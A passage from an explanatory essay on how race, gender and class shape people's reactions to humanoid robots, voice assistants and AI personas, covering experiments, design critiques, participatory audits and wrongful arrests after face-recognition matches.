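But fieldwork has limits too. Nobody watching a robot in a shopping mall could see a delay of 7 milliseconds. Because most humanoid robots are white or silver, an observer will also seldom see anyone meet a dark one, let alone be able to compare reactions to dark and light versions of the same robot. Obadia and the experimenters could both be right if people have a slight bias that rarely affects what they do.

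### Do people see robots as having a race?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who co-wrote the first robot shooter study, argues in *Do robots have race?* (2019) that race is a social relation, not a biological fact about bodies, so robots can have a race without having ancestors. In his view, robots have a race if people identify them as Black, white or Asian, and if this affects how people treat them in much the same way as race affects how people treat one another.

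People identify robots by race when asked. In the two-color shooter experiment, 86% of participants assigned a race to the robots, as did 75% in the three-color experiment, even though "does not apply" was the first option listed. One objection is that asking about a robot's race suggests that it has one. Sparrow thinks this objection is slightly misplaced, because people's considered opinions are part of what researchers want to know, but he recommends also asking people to describe robots in their own words, to see whether they mention race unprompted.

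The evidence that people treat robots according to their apparent race and gender is more limited. It includes a delay of a few milliseconds, a set of job choices that cleanliness and dirt could partly explain, and YouTube comments about three robots, Bina48, Nadine and Yangyang. The comments are the clearest evidence, because people who use racial stereotypes about a robot have noticed its apparent race. But these three robots look almost human, so we would expect viewers to notice it.

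These experiments provide little evidence about whether people see an ordinary white plastic robot as a white person. Bartneck and colleagues gave the light Nao a human skin tone instead of leaving it in its original white plastic, as Ackerman reports, and Addison and colleagues did the same. They suggest repeating the task with true black and white, and with colors such as blue and green. Until someone does, the claim that most robots are racially white rests mainly on cultural interpretation.

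Tesla's Optimus robot is mostly white, with a black head and black panels, and experts disagree about what race, if any, its design suggests. The digital ethics specialist Davi Ottenheimer said that Tesla's 2021 presentation of the concept evoked blackface and the fantasy of a controllable Black servant. In Scientific American, Sparrow read the design as white, while Obadia suspected that an excessive focus on race distorts how people see robots' colors. Bartneck, whose experiment started much of this debate, told the magazine that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine" and warned against sensationalism.

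### The experiment that would test a combined effect

Researchers need at least four versions of a robot to test whether people treat a Black-looking female robot worse than the separate effects of race and gender predict: Black and female, Black and male, white and female, and white and male. They would randomly assign people to the versions and measure an outcome such as trust, obedience or abusive language. The interaction between race and gender is the gap in that outcome between the two female robots minus the gap between the two male ones.

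Researchers should test several designs of each version of the robot, with different faces and voices. If each version has only one design, participants might dislike a particular face, and the researchers would mistake this for a reaction to race or gender. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, just as sending out more résumés can't fix a badly chosen name in a résumé audit.

The number of participants is the main obstacle. As in an audit, an interaction is harder to detect than a gap between two groups. With four versions shown to equal numbers of people, its standard error is twice that of the average effect of race. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level. The total number of people they need is about

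4 × (2.8/d)² for the average effect of race, and

16 × (2.8/d)² for the interaction.

For a fairly small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, this gives:

| What the researchers want to detect | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of race | 0.2 | 784 |
| Interaction of the same size | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| Interaction half that size | 0.1 | 12,544 |

Studies of robots are usually much smaller. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2023) identified 553 relevant papers on the gender of humanoid robots and reviewed 35 of them. Those 35 had 3,902 participants altogether, or about 111 per paper. A typical study of that size would be unlikely to detect a small average effect of gender and would have almost no chance of detecting a small interaction with race.

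Researchers can recruit fewer participants if they show everyone all four versions of the robot, as the shooter tasks do with light and dark robots. Comparing each participant's responses with one another removes much of the noise. But people who see four robots differing only in race and gender may guess the study's purpose and try to appear unbiased.

The participants' own identities matter too. The two job-choice experiments included 269 Black participants, perhaps 135 of them women. He and colleagues analyzed participants' race and gender separately, so they don't report whether Black women chose differently from Black men or white women. They could check this with their existing data, but with so few Black women they could detect only a fairly large difference.

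Adding class would make the experiment harder still. Researchers would need eight versions of the robot to test whether a woman's name, a foreign accent and a cleaning job together make people treat it like an immigrant maid. They would also need about 12,500 people to detect a three-way interaction of a fifth of a standard deviation, or fewer if each person saw several versions.

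## How robots and assistants are designed and described

Recoloring a robot shows researchers how people react to the color, but not why manufacturers make so many robots white or why so many assistants speak in women's voices. Scholars who study these design choices look at the machines, the stories behind them and the jobs companies sell them to do. They write about class far more than auditors do, because the first robots were cheap labor.

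### Class, gender and race in *R.U.R.*

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1921 play by Karel Čapek. In Czech, *robota* means forced labor. In the play, a factory on a remote island makes workers out of artificial flesh and ships them around the world. They look so human that a visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes the director's typist for a woman and his managers for robots. The director, Harry Domin, tells her that the best worker is the cheapest one. The company's engineer therefore left out human activities that weaving or calculating doesn't require, such as playing the violin.

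Helena asks why the factory makes female robots when gender means nothing to them. Domin calls it "a matter of supply and demand", because customers are used to women as housemaids, shop staff and typists. Ten years later, after robots in Le Havre form a union, the managers plan a factory for every country. Each will make robots with a different color, hair and language, and train them to hate robots from the other factories.

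The company starts with a class of workers that it can own. It gives some of them a gender to suit their jobs, and decides to create races only when the workers organize. A reader interested only in gender would notice the typist and the maids but miss that the company owns the male robots too, and one interested only in race would have little to discuss until the union formed. This is Čapek's fiction, not evidence about real manufacturers, but it neatly illustrates the structural claim.

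The robots also have ranks. In the 1923 English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Domin sells "finer and coarser grades" and shows Helena a manual laborer as powerful as a small tractor before he calls in the typist. Helena's human nanny, herself a servant, despises the robots as heathens.

### Sparrow's two readings

Sparrow thinks Čapek cared more about class than about the slave trade. But when American writers began writing about robots, their stories of uprisings drew on fears of slave revolts. Sparrow relies on the scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, who compares debates about whether robots could be sentient with older debates about whether Africans had souls. In this reading, a robot of any color stands for a racialized underclass.

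Sparrow's other reading concerns the robot's appearance. Classic science fiction showed a clean, white and silver future inhabited almost entirely by white people, and engineers built the machines they had grown up seeing on screen. Sparrow concludes that modern robots have "White bodies but servile (read 'Black') souls". This reading is compatible with the first, which concerns the robot's job rather than its looks.

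In *Robotics has a race problem*, Sparrow (2019) describes a dilemma for designers. Making every robot look white treats white people as the standard humans, but making some look Black or brown presents people of those races as machines that take orders. Sparrow suggests making robots blue or green, or giving them nonhuman shapes. He concedes, however, that people might still see any non-white humanoid in a service job as Black or brown.

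This dilemma is as much about class as about color, and it is hard to avoid if nearly all humanoid robots do servants' work. A Black-looking robot that taught surgeons or supervised a building site would fit the servant stereotype much less closely, even if somebody owned it. Sparrow makes the related point that a company's product range could be diverse and still racist if it sold white robots as teachers, Black robots as shoeshiners and brown robots as butlers.

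### What a count of white robots shows

Sparrow also counted colors in the ABOT database, a catalog of robots from laboratories around the world that gives each a score for human likeness. He left out the least human-looking machines, which left 125:

| Surface | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely white | 61 | 49% |
| Almost entirely white | 21 | 17% |
| Mostly white, with a large area of another color | 8 | 6% |
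| Silver | 16 | 13% |
| Blue, red, green, yellow or another bright color | 14 | 11% |
| Gray | 2 | 2% |
| Black or brown | 3 | 2% |

From the first three rows, Sparrow estimates that people would probably see 66% to 72% of these robots as racially white. That estimate may be slightly high, because he also notes that five of the robots with white skin tones have hair or features meant to look Asian. If all five are in the first two rows, the range falls to about 62% to 68%.

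The bigger inference is from white plastic to white people as a race. Many household appliances are also white, so it would help to compare the share of robots that are white with the share of dishwashers and routers from the same years that are. If appliances were white just as often, we could infer little from the color about how designers think of robots. Sparrow could still reply that people might see a white humanoid robot as having a race, even though they don't see a white dishwasher that way. He regards this as a question for experiments.

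Sparrow's best example of a robot with a race is Rastus, which the American company Westinghouse built around 1930. It had black rubber skin, caricatured African features and a sharecropper's overalls, and its operators shot an apple off its head in public shows. He argues that if a black surface could make Rastus Black, white surfaces may make other robots white. But Rastus also had a face, a costume and a name, so it shows only that several cues together can give a robot a race.

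One of those cues was class. Simone Browne, whom Sparrow cites, argues that Rastus reassured white factory workers that they would still rank above Black workers even if robots threatened their jobs. This may explain why Westinghouse dressed an advanced machine as a poor farmhand. The company's letters and advertising plans would be better evidence for this explanation than the robot itself.

### *The Whiteness of AI*

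*The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) extends the argument to assistants, stock pictures and films. In April 2020, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence robot", using an anonymous browser so their search histories wouldn't affect the results. Most of the humanoid figures they found were white in color, looked like white people, or both. Cave and Dihal also cite film robots that white actors play or voice, including the Terminator and HAL 9000.

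They offer three explanations. Mostly white designers may treat white as the default. Western culture may also link intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so people expect an intelligent machine to look white. Finally, white robots let white people imagine a life of ease without people of color, even as servants.

Cave and Dihal consider the first explanation insufficient, because the same film industry has often given aliens non-white traits. They mention Ming the Merciless, the emperor in *Flash Gordon*, whom his creators drew as an East Asian villain. This shows that white writers can imagine non-white beings. But Superman is a white alien, so we would need to count aliens and robots from the same period to know whether robots are unusually white.

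The second and third explanations are hard to test separately. A white robot doctor fits the idea that people associate professions with whiteness, and a white robot maid fits the idea that they want to remove servants of color. Researchers might be able to distinguish the two from designers' notes, but not from a photograph of the robot. Cave and Dihal acknowledge that all their explanations need further study.

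Quillette's hostile essay *The White of the AI* (2021) objects that the essence of AI is automated mathematics and logic, not oppression. That fairly describes the software, but Cave and Dihal are writing about how people picture and package it, including features the software doesn't need, such as a blue-eyed face.

Cave and Dihal's most useful evidence about class is an anecdote from Ruha Benjamin. A former Apple employee worked on Siri's speech recognition for several kinds of English, including Indian and Singaporean. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". The boss apparently assumed that its speakers couldn't afford an iPhone. Explaining the reply requires both race and class, because the boss cited a strategy of selling to wealthy customers but overlooked the Black customers among them. The anecdote is only one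 employee's recollection of a single conversation.

### Wives, secretaries and maids

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, replies that designers are mostly making idealized daughters, wives and secretaries, not machines in their own image. David Hanson, the creator of the humanoid robot Sophia, said he based its features partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife. Siri, Alexa and Cortana all have women's names, and Park describes their voices as soft and patient. But Park reads 14 of the top 18 pictures in Cave and Dihal's robot search as men, with square jaws and broad shoulders. Several pose like Rodin's *Thinker*.

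People therefore imagine AI as a white man who thinks, but the assistants they buy are presented as helpful white women. A study of race alone would classify both as white and miss the gendered split between thinking and helping. A study of gender alone would identify the assistant as female but might overlook her race. Park suggests that a white-sounding voice signals reliability and a feminine one signals care.

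Hipólito, Winkle and Lie (2023), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, call voice assistants "the smart wife", a phrase from a book by Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy. But wives, secretaries and maids have different positions. In the United States, a wife did housework unpaid, white women held most secretarial jobs until well into the twentieth century, and many Black women could find work only in other people's homes. A voice assistant does parts of all three jobs when it keeps the calendar, orders the groceries and turns off the lights. An intersectional reader could argue that giving it a secretary's voice makes a maid's work sound more respectable and hides the women who used to do that work.

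Siri did the same tasks in Britain with a man's voice, which an intersectional reader might say sounds like a butler's. If so, the idea of service comes mainly from the job, and the voice only suggests which kind of servant. That supports the interpretation based on class but weakens the claim that companies need a woman's voice to market an assistant as obedient.

Adding more kinds of people to the cast doesn't necessarily reduce stereotyping. Cave and Dihal objected that a white actor voices Bender Rodríguez, the Mexican-built robot who drinks, smokes and gambles in the cartoon *Futurama*. Park replies that a Mexican actor would still be voicing a stereotype of working-class Mexican men. In their response, *Race and AI* (2021), Cave and Dihal argue that audiences let white characters stand for humanity but expect a person of color to represent a whole group. White machines can therefore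 be geniuses, children or killers, while the few non-white ones get a narrower range of roles.

### Replacing workers and hiding them

In *Surrogate Humanity*, Atanasoski and Vora (2019) argue that robots and AI serve as surrogates for human workers in an economy shaped by racism and patriarchy. They say service machines replace people, many of them women of color, from whom richer households have long expected service, and make the remaining workers harder to see. In an earlier article of the same name, they write that building old hierarchies into devices makes the technology seem "human-free" (Atanasoski and Vora, 2015).

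When a household asks a smart speaker to order detergent, a pleasant voice confirms the order and a box arrives the next day. Miners, assembly workers, people who label recordings, warehouse staff and a driver all help, but the customer speaks only to the machine. Park, citing Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's study of how Alexa is produced, argues that such technology increases the need for dirty work.

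Advertisements can hide workers as well. Cave and Dihal cite Jennifer Rhee's observation that advertisements for household robots show white middle-class families at leisure. The robot frees the white wife from housework, and the woman of color whom the family might have paid to do it doesn't appear. Someone who considered only gender would count this as progress for women.

The claim about hidden workers is the easier one to check. Payrolls and contractors' records could show who does the work behind an assistant, where they live and what they earn. If most were well-paid engineers in rich countries, the argument would fail for that product. It is much harder to show that a machine's design makes customers forget these people, because customers also rarely think about who makes other products, such as shoes.

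The claim about replacement also needs a comparison with ordinary appliances. Washing machines took over much of servants' work without talking or having names. A critic would have to show that the voice and personality have an effect of their own, perhaps by keeping customers used to giving orders to a woman. In *R.U.R.*, Domin defends his robots by saying they will free everyone from drudgery, and the company's builder answers that the shareholders wanted only their dividend. A cleaner who loses her job to a robot may care more about who benefits from it than about whether the robot looks like her.

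### Bina48

Bina48 is a talking robotic head that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt commissioned from Hanson Robotics and modeled on her wife, Bina, who is African American. According to an essay in Glass Bead, it dates from 2010, combines a robotic face with a chatbot and belongs to Rothblatt's Terasem Movement. The artist Stephanie Dinkins, who is Black, began recording conversations with it in 2014. She asked it about topics including family and racism, and was troubled by how superficial its answers about race were.

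An analysis of gender alone would group Bina48 with Sophia, since Hanson's company based both partly on somebody's wife. If the analysis considered only race, it might praise Bina48 as a rare Black android. Both would overlook who decides what a machine with a Black woman's face can say about being a Black woman. Dinkins's questions address this, and they show that a designer can copy a woman's appearance without conveying much of her experience.

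The skeptic can fairly reply that chatbots of that period gave thin answers about most subjects, so we would need to compare Bina48's answers about race with its answers about, say, music. The skeptic can also point out that Bina Rothblatt is one individual, married to a wealthy executive, and her views on racism need not match those of Dinkins or of poorer Black women. Class also matters because Bina48 doesn't clean or fetch anything, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that a Black-looking robot must represent a servant.

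### Liv

Liv was a character Meta created for Facebook and Instagram, with AI-generated pictures and a chatbot that answered messages. Its profile described a "proud Black queer momma" of two. In January 2025, the journalist Karen Attiah asked the chatbot who had made it, and it replied that its creators were mostly white men and included no Black people. After a public outcry, Meta deleted Liv and similar characters. The company said they were part of an early test and that it removed them because a bug kept people from blocking them.

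An intersectional reader would notice that Meta chose a Black mother persona to offer strangers warmth and frank talk at any hour, which recalls the "Mammy" caricature of a devoted servant. Someone who looked only at gender would see another friendly female chatbot, and someone who looked only at race would see a company putting on a Black identity. Even considering race and gender together would leave out the profile's use of a queer identity. Meta also stood to profit from the attention without having to pay or consult any Black queer mothers.

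But a chatbot's account of its makers is poor evidence. Language models produce plausible answers to questions about themselves, and nobody outside Meta could check Liv's answer against a staff list. The "Mammy" reading is also uncertain, since the Mammy figure looks after a white family and Liv supposedly had a family of her own. Meta's other characters included "Grandpa Brian", a retired Black businessman, so the company may simply have wanted a varied cast. Critics would also have had reason to object if all the characters had been white.

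### Optimus

The dispute over whether Tesla's black-and-white Optimus robot evokes blackface or a white person is mostly about its color scheme. Sparrow told Scientific American that he suspected Tesla had avoided an all-white design so that it could defend the result.

That suspicion may be correct, but critics can easily interpret any design to fit the theory. They could take an all-white Optimus as another white robot and an all-black one as a Black servant. They have taken the mixed version as blackface and as an attempt to avoid criticism. Color schemes can't test the theory if all of them support it. This is the best reason to take seriously Obadia's and Bartneck's warnings against seeing race in every color.

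Tesla has been much more explicit about class. When Elon Musk presented the concept for the Optimus robot in 2021, he said that it would do dangerous, repetitive and boring work and might fetch the groceries. He also said that people would be able to outrun it and probably overpower it. His pitch resembles Domin's in the play *R.U.R.* At a publicity event in 2024, Optimus robots served drinks with help from people who controlled them remotely, so the machines hid the workers behind the service.

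A gender-only reading would contrast a broad-shouldered laborer named Optimus with a soft-voiced helper named Alexa. A race-only reading would get no further than the color of Optimus's panels. Both leave out that Tesla is offering employers a worker they can own, and both overlook the people who do those jobs now. A skeptic would say that tractors also do heavy work for their owners. Whether that objection holds depends on whether a human shape changes how people think about the work, which only experiments can show.

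### What an audit of an assigned identity would record

An auditor can't calculate an impact ratio for a single robot, but can record facts that would make arguments like these less speculative:

| | Bina48 | Liv | Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed it | Hanson Robotics, for Martine Rothblatt | Meta | Tesla |
| Whom it imitates | Bina Rothblatt | A type of person | A human body in general |
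| Its job | Conversation | Posting and chatting | Manual labor |
| What outsiders would need to know | Who chose or edited its answers about race | Who wrote the profile, and whom they consulted | Why Tesla chose the colors, and who operates it remotely |

An auditor should record the designers' race and gender, but can conclude little from them alone. Ulnicane (2024) analyzed four prominent reports on intersectionality in AI, which trace bias in voice assistants and humanoid robots to a largely white and male workforce. Park doubts that more diverse hiring would be enough, because a diverse team can still have orders to build a cheerful servant. The auditor should therefore also note who approved the design, what alternatives the team rejected and why.

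Hipólito and colleagues argue that a robot's appearance matters less by itself than its position in relation to people. To record that position, an auditor would ask whether the robot gives or takes instructions, whether it can refuse an abusive request, what it costs, and which customers the company hopes to attract. The auditor would also note its accent and vocabulary. These details would help the auditor account for class, which a list of voices and skin colors would leave out.

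When a machine copies a real person, auditors should record whether that person agreed and was paid. If it copies a type of person instead, they could ask several people, including members of the group concerned, to describe the machine before anyone mentions race or gender. If those descriptions differ as widely as the experts' descriptions of Optimus, auditors should record "unclear".

The record is more informative when it covers a company's whole range. Suppose a company sells 20 robot characters, five each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women (the numbers are invented). Counts by gender and by race would both be even. But if all five Black women clean houses while the other 15 characters teach, diagnose or manage, the company has reproduced an old division of labor. Only a table that combines race, gender and job would show this. The auditor wouldn't need a significance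 test to describe the pattern, because the 20 characters are the whole range, not a sample.

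## Interviews, workshops and individual cases

Auditors can count only what someone has decided to record, so researchers who ask people about their own experience of AI sometimes hear about problems that no audit has measured. But the researchers can't tell from a few accounts how common those problems are.

### Problems nobody had measured

*What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2026) follows ten Black girls aged 10 to 12 who spent seven weekends in early 2025 at a youth center in Pittsburgh, writing stories and illustrating them with AI. One girl asked for a 14-year-old rock star with "light skin", a common phrase among Black Americans for lighter-complexioned Black people, and got a picture of a white girl. Asking for "a light chocolate skin" worked better, but when she then asked for a full-body picture, it showed a white girl again. Another girl asked for "darker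 skin" more than six times without success. When a third asked for shorter hair and darker skin in a picture of a girl in pajamas, the software drew a boy.

The harm was the extra attempts that nearly all the girls who drew human characters had to make. An auditor who looked only at the finished pictures would miss this and conclude that the software can draw Black girls. Li and colleagues had no white girls or Black boys for comparison, so we don't know how many attempts other children would have needed.

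*Grillz on a hijabi* (Solyst, Fong and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day fashion design workshop for five Black girls aged 14 to 18. Biased models and faulty safety filters kept the girls from producing pictures that reflected their ideas, bodies and cultures. The researchers had recruited for race and gender, but all five girls happened to be Muslim, so the workshop also revealed problems involving religion. The organizers had shown the girls examples of biased AI beforehand, which may have made them quicker to notice bias but wouldn't have made a filter block a harmless picture.

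An audit can miss harms by measuring the wrong thing. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT. Men, women and non-binary or transgender participants found it about equally accurate, but non-binary participants were especially likely to get condescending or stereotyped portrayals. Black users in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) reported that AI editors often suggest changing or removing words and names that are common among Black people. An audit that scored these editors on standard English might count some of those suggestions as correct.

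### The carers' workshop

Robertson, Magee and Soldatić (2022), in *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm*, describe a workshop in Sydney with 17 parents in their 50s and 60s. All were first-generation migrants from China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Korea or Japan who cared full-time for autistic adult children with high support needs. The researchers asked the parents to work in small groups and design a technology to help them.

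Every group designed a care robot. One man's group drew Doraemon, a robot cat from a Japanese comic who befriends a boy and helps him with bullies and schoolwork. Their Doraemon would warn the man's daughter of danger, clean up after her, teach her to consider other people, explain to other carers how she speaks, and comfort her when she was sad. Other groups wanted robots that could hug, play and dance.

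Translation was important to these parents because services and many devices worked only in English, so they spoke English to their children even when their own English was limited. Some of the children spoke very little. An auditor could easily miss this problem, because a company could test its voice assistant on migrants' accents, and separately on autistic people's speech, without ever testing it on a conversation between a migrant parent and an autistic child.

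Robertson and colleagues conclude that culture, generation and experience of caring combined to shape what the parents wanted. The robots they wanted would do what a parent does, including watching the children and controlling their behavior, rather than cure anybody or make the children more independent. The researchers point out that this is a utopia for the carers, but not necessarily for the people they care for. In a later summary, *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm*, Magee (2023) adds that autistic people's own views are still needed.

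The researchers also worry that the lovable cat kept the group from discussing more likely technologies, such as apps that monitor disabled people and send the data to companies. They conclude that including more people in existing plans for AI isn't enough. They argue that researchers should also question whether AI can deliver "care" and "fairness", and should let people like these parents influence what gets built.

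The workshop is good evidence that some users want things designers might not think of, but weaker evidence that migration or culture explains the difference. The researchers contrast the parents' enthusiasm with the reaction of mostly white service providers in earlier groups, who feared that AI would take over disability work. But the groups' different roles could also explain this contrast, since AI could take the providers' jobs and relieve the parents of chores. White Australian parents of autistic adults probably wouldn't have chosen Doraemon, but they might also have wanted a robot.

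Doraemon also complicates the argument that a robot of any color represents a servant. These parents were thinking of a friend, while the fictional androids Robertson grew up with were mostly servile or threatening.

In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), researchers asked 24 nursing assistants and home aides, 23 of them women and 18 of them Pacific Islanders, to criticize and redesign a care system built around ambient intelligence, which is technology embedded in a person's surroundings. Paid carers can describe effects on their work that parents might not consider, but neither workshop included the people receiving care.

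### Categories people reject

Robertson and colleagues had trouble with labels when they tested language models for bias. They counted "Deaf" and "Autistic" as disabilities, although some Deaf and autistic communities reject that description. They also note that "Asian" usually means East Asian in Australia but South Asian in Britain. An auditor who compared rates for "Asian women" in the two countries would be comparing different groups and couldn't tell this from the figures.

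An auditor can sometimes keep a category that a participant rejects. A Deaf person may not consider herself disabled but still want to know whether software treats people labeled "disabled" worse. To check this, the auditor can keep the official label and record the person's own description beside it.

### Putting Black women at the center of design

In *Bringing Black Feminist's Thoughts, Self-Definitions, and Creative Agency to Digital Media*, Bosley, Blunt and colleagues use their own experience as evidence. Eight of the nine identify as women of the African diaspora, and they state their backgrounds so that readers can judge where their views come from. Following Patricia Hill Collins, they hold that Black women have critical knowledge from their experience that others may lack.

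Bosley and colleagues give the example of a study by Rankin and Irish, who collected Black women's accounts of playing video games and turned them into design recommendations. The women wanted authentic cultural experiences, characters with intersecting identities, accurate portrayals of the variety of Black women's bodies, and more ways to customize characters. Another example is *Clouds Over Sidra*, a virtual reality film narrated by a 12-year-old Syrian refugee. Viewers are supposed to put themselves in her place, but they don't see her until the end. Bosley and colleagues object that this makes the girl a tool for the viewer's feelings.

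It is fair to ask whether other methods would have produced the same recommendations for games, and this could be tested. Two teams could design a game from the same brief, with only one team working with Black women. Other Black women could then rate both games without knowing which team made which.

Such work seems fairly rare in AI research. Slater-Taylor's *The Intersectional Divide* reviewed 157 papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that 39 focused on Black women or girls, while the other 118 left them out or treated them as data points. The search terms included broad words such as "diversity", so these figures don't show what share of the whole field focuses on Black women or girls. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 77 papers that named Black communities, and 15 of them reported intersectional findings.

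*Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers and found that most of the effort went into technical methods of detecting bias. The papers tended to trace harm only as far as the dataset, while 28 news articles, reports and opinion pieces traced it to history and institutions.

A team can also consult people before there is a system to audit. *Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers* describes six focus groups with pregnant women and new mothers of color, 43% of them Black, held to decide what the health chatbot should cover.

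### Audits by the people affected

In a *participatory audit*, people affected by a system help examine it. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) ran one with 16 queer people at an AI conference. Four groups of four each considered one type of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells personalized ads, a filter that removes sexual images, and the work of labeling hateful posts to train such filters. The groups had 30 minutes to list harms and trace each to a stage of development.

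The group discussing the image filter thought the most important question was who had defined "sexually explicit". If the definition treats a drag performer as indecent, removing her picture will count as correct every time, and the error rate will not reveal the problem. The labeling group pointed out that queer workers may spend their days reading hatred of people like themselves. Measuring the finished filter's accuracy would not reveal that either.

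The therapy group feared that a flattering chatbot would keep young people from seeking professional help. But they thought the chatbot might do more good than harm for those who have no affirming therapist or can't safely see one.

Pranav and colleagues acknowledge the audit's limits. The participants all had technical backgrounds in AI, and nobody asked about their race or other demographics, so the audit can't show whether Black queer women face different problems from white queer men. All the groups used similar worksheets, which may be why they reached similar conclusions. Nobody ran a technical audit of the same systems, so we don't know what such an audit would have missed. The write-up also mixes participants' remarks with findings from published research, so it's hard to tell how much came from the participants.

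In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), workshops with educators in Hawai'i showed that local context affects which AI outputs people find concerning. The tool *WeAudit* (2025) aims to help users report harms in a form that developers can act on. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that existing audits can miss harms that develop as a person uses a personalized system. A chatbot that has learned a woman's religion and income over several months may answer her differently than it would answer a stranger in a test.

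### Wrongful arrests after face searches

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a 32-year-old Black woman, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). A face search had produced her name, and a witness then picked her out of a photo lineup.

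The lineup isn't independent evidence, since a witness will tend to pick the lookalike the software found if the other faces are less similar. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

Woodruff's pregnancy should have made the police doubt the match, and it presumably made jail harder to bear. An audit of error rates would count her case as one false match like any other. But a pregnant white woman could have suffered the same harm, so the case alone doesn't show that race and gender interacted.

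A judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025. She called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the police lacked probable cause (*Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*, Michigan Chronicle). The lawyer said an appeal was under way.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit go ahead. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, alleges that the detective relied only on the face recognition match. The ruling may not help people in Woodruff's position if courts accept a lineup built around a match as corroboration. In a settlement with another wrongly arrested man, Detroit has since agreed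 not to hold lineups based on a face match alone.

### Having to prove the software wrong

Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Yu and Wessler recount how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to an email list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Maryland detectives thought the two women looked alike and got warrants. They didn't check whether Williams could have been in the state, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. She spent six months in jail and lost her job. When the last charges were dropped, the jail released her in December, halfway across the country from home, with no phone or money.

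Other people have also had to clear themselves after facial-recognition matches. Robert Dillon told Florida police that he had been more than 300 miles away, but they used the face match to undermine his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Lacsina's *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother accused of bank theft in North Dakota, spent nearly six months in jail and that bank records helped to clear her.

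Each of these people counts once in a false positive rate, whether they lose an hour or half a year to the mistake. How much they lose probably depends a good deal on class, as in Hoffmann's example of the benefits office. Race is not always involved, since Williams and Dillon are both white.

### Why most of the known cases involve men

In 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after face searches. Eleven are men and three are women. They write that most of the 14 are Black, which means at least eight. One of the women, Kimberlee Williams, is white, so at least six of the 14 are Black men, the largest group on the list. The British laboratory test, however, found many more false matches for Black women than for Black men.

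The two findings are compatible because, as the laboratory pointed out, false matches also depend on whom the police search for. BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, all for Black males. They searched for 115 people in 2020, of whom all but four were Black and most were male. The city allows face searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, which probably raises the share of men among those searched for.

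Suppose that a police force runs 90 searches for Black men and 10 for Black women, and none of the people it is looking for are in the database. With the error rates from the British test, the expected numbers of false matches are:

| Threshold | Searches for Black men | Searches for Black women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 24 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With a low threshold or none, most false matches involve men, even though the software is worse at recognizing women. At a threshold of 0.80, the gap in error rates is so large that women get more false matches, even though men are searched for nine times as often. Differences in whom the police search for can therefore explain the American pattern only if the police use fairly loose settings. American police forces also use other software and databases, with which Black women may not be at the same disadvantage.

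A false match can appear on the ACLU's list only if it leads to an arrest that becomes public. Osorio's 2024 arrest wasn't on the list. Detroit's police department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often face searches lead to arrests or convictions, so nobody can calculate a wrongful arrest rate for Black women or any other group.

A few white victims of false matches don't show that facial recognition software is unbiased, because software that makes more mistakes on Black people will still make some on white people. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* suggests that more cases like Dillon's could weaken the argument that the software is biased. But to compare error rates for the two groups, we would need to know how many searches the police ran for each.

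### When a few people speak for a group

These studies have small samples of people who chose to take part. Girls who sign up for an AI storytelling program may be more patient with the software, or more critical of it, than most girls. People who sue the police have found a lawyer, which many others in their position may be unable to do.

Some studies don't hear from the group directly. Mann, Kuypers and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptability of digital health solutions and AI*, interviewed five community leaders about what perimenopausal women facing health inequalities across Britain would accept. A leader may know hundreds of these women, but she is most likely to hear from those who come to her organization. This problem is more serious in the carers' workshop, because parents and their autistic children may want opposite things from a robot that controls behavior.

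Researchers can reduce the risk by talking to several groups separately and publishing their disagreements. They should also avoid presenting one person's account as the view of Black women in general, which would repeat the mistake of averaging over differences within a group.

### From an account to a test

Even a single account can tell an auditor what to measure and whom to compare:

| What people reported | What an auditor could measure | Whom to compare |
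|---|---|---|
| Girls had to keep asking for darker skin | Attempts needed to get the picture requested | Black and white girls and boys |
| Filters blocked harmless fashion designs | Share of harmless clothing requests refused | Black and white models, with and without a hijab |
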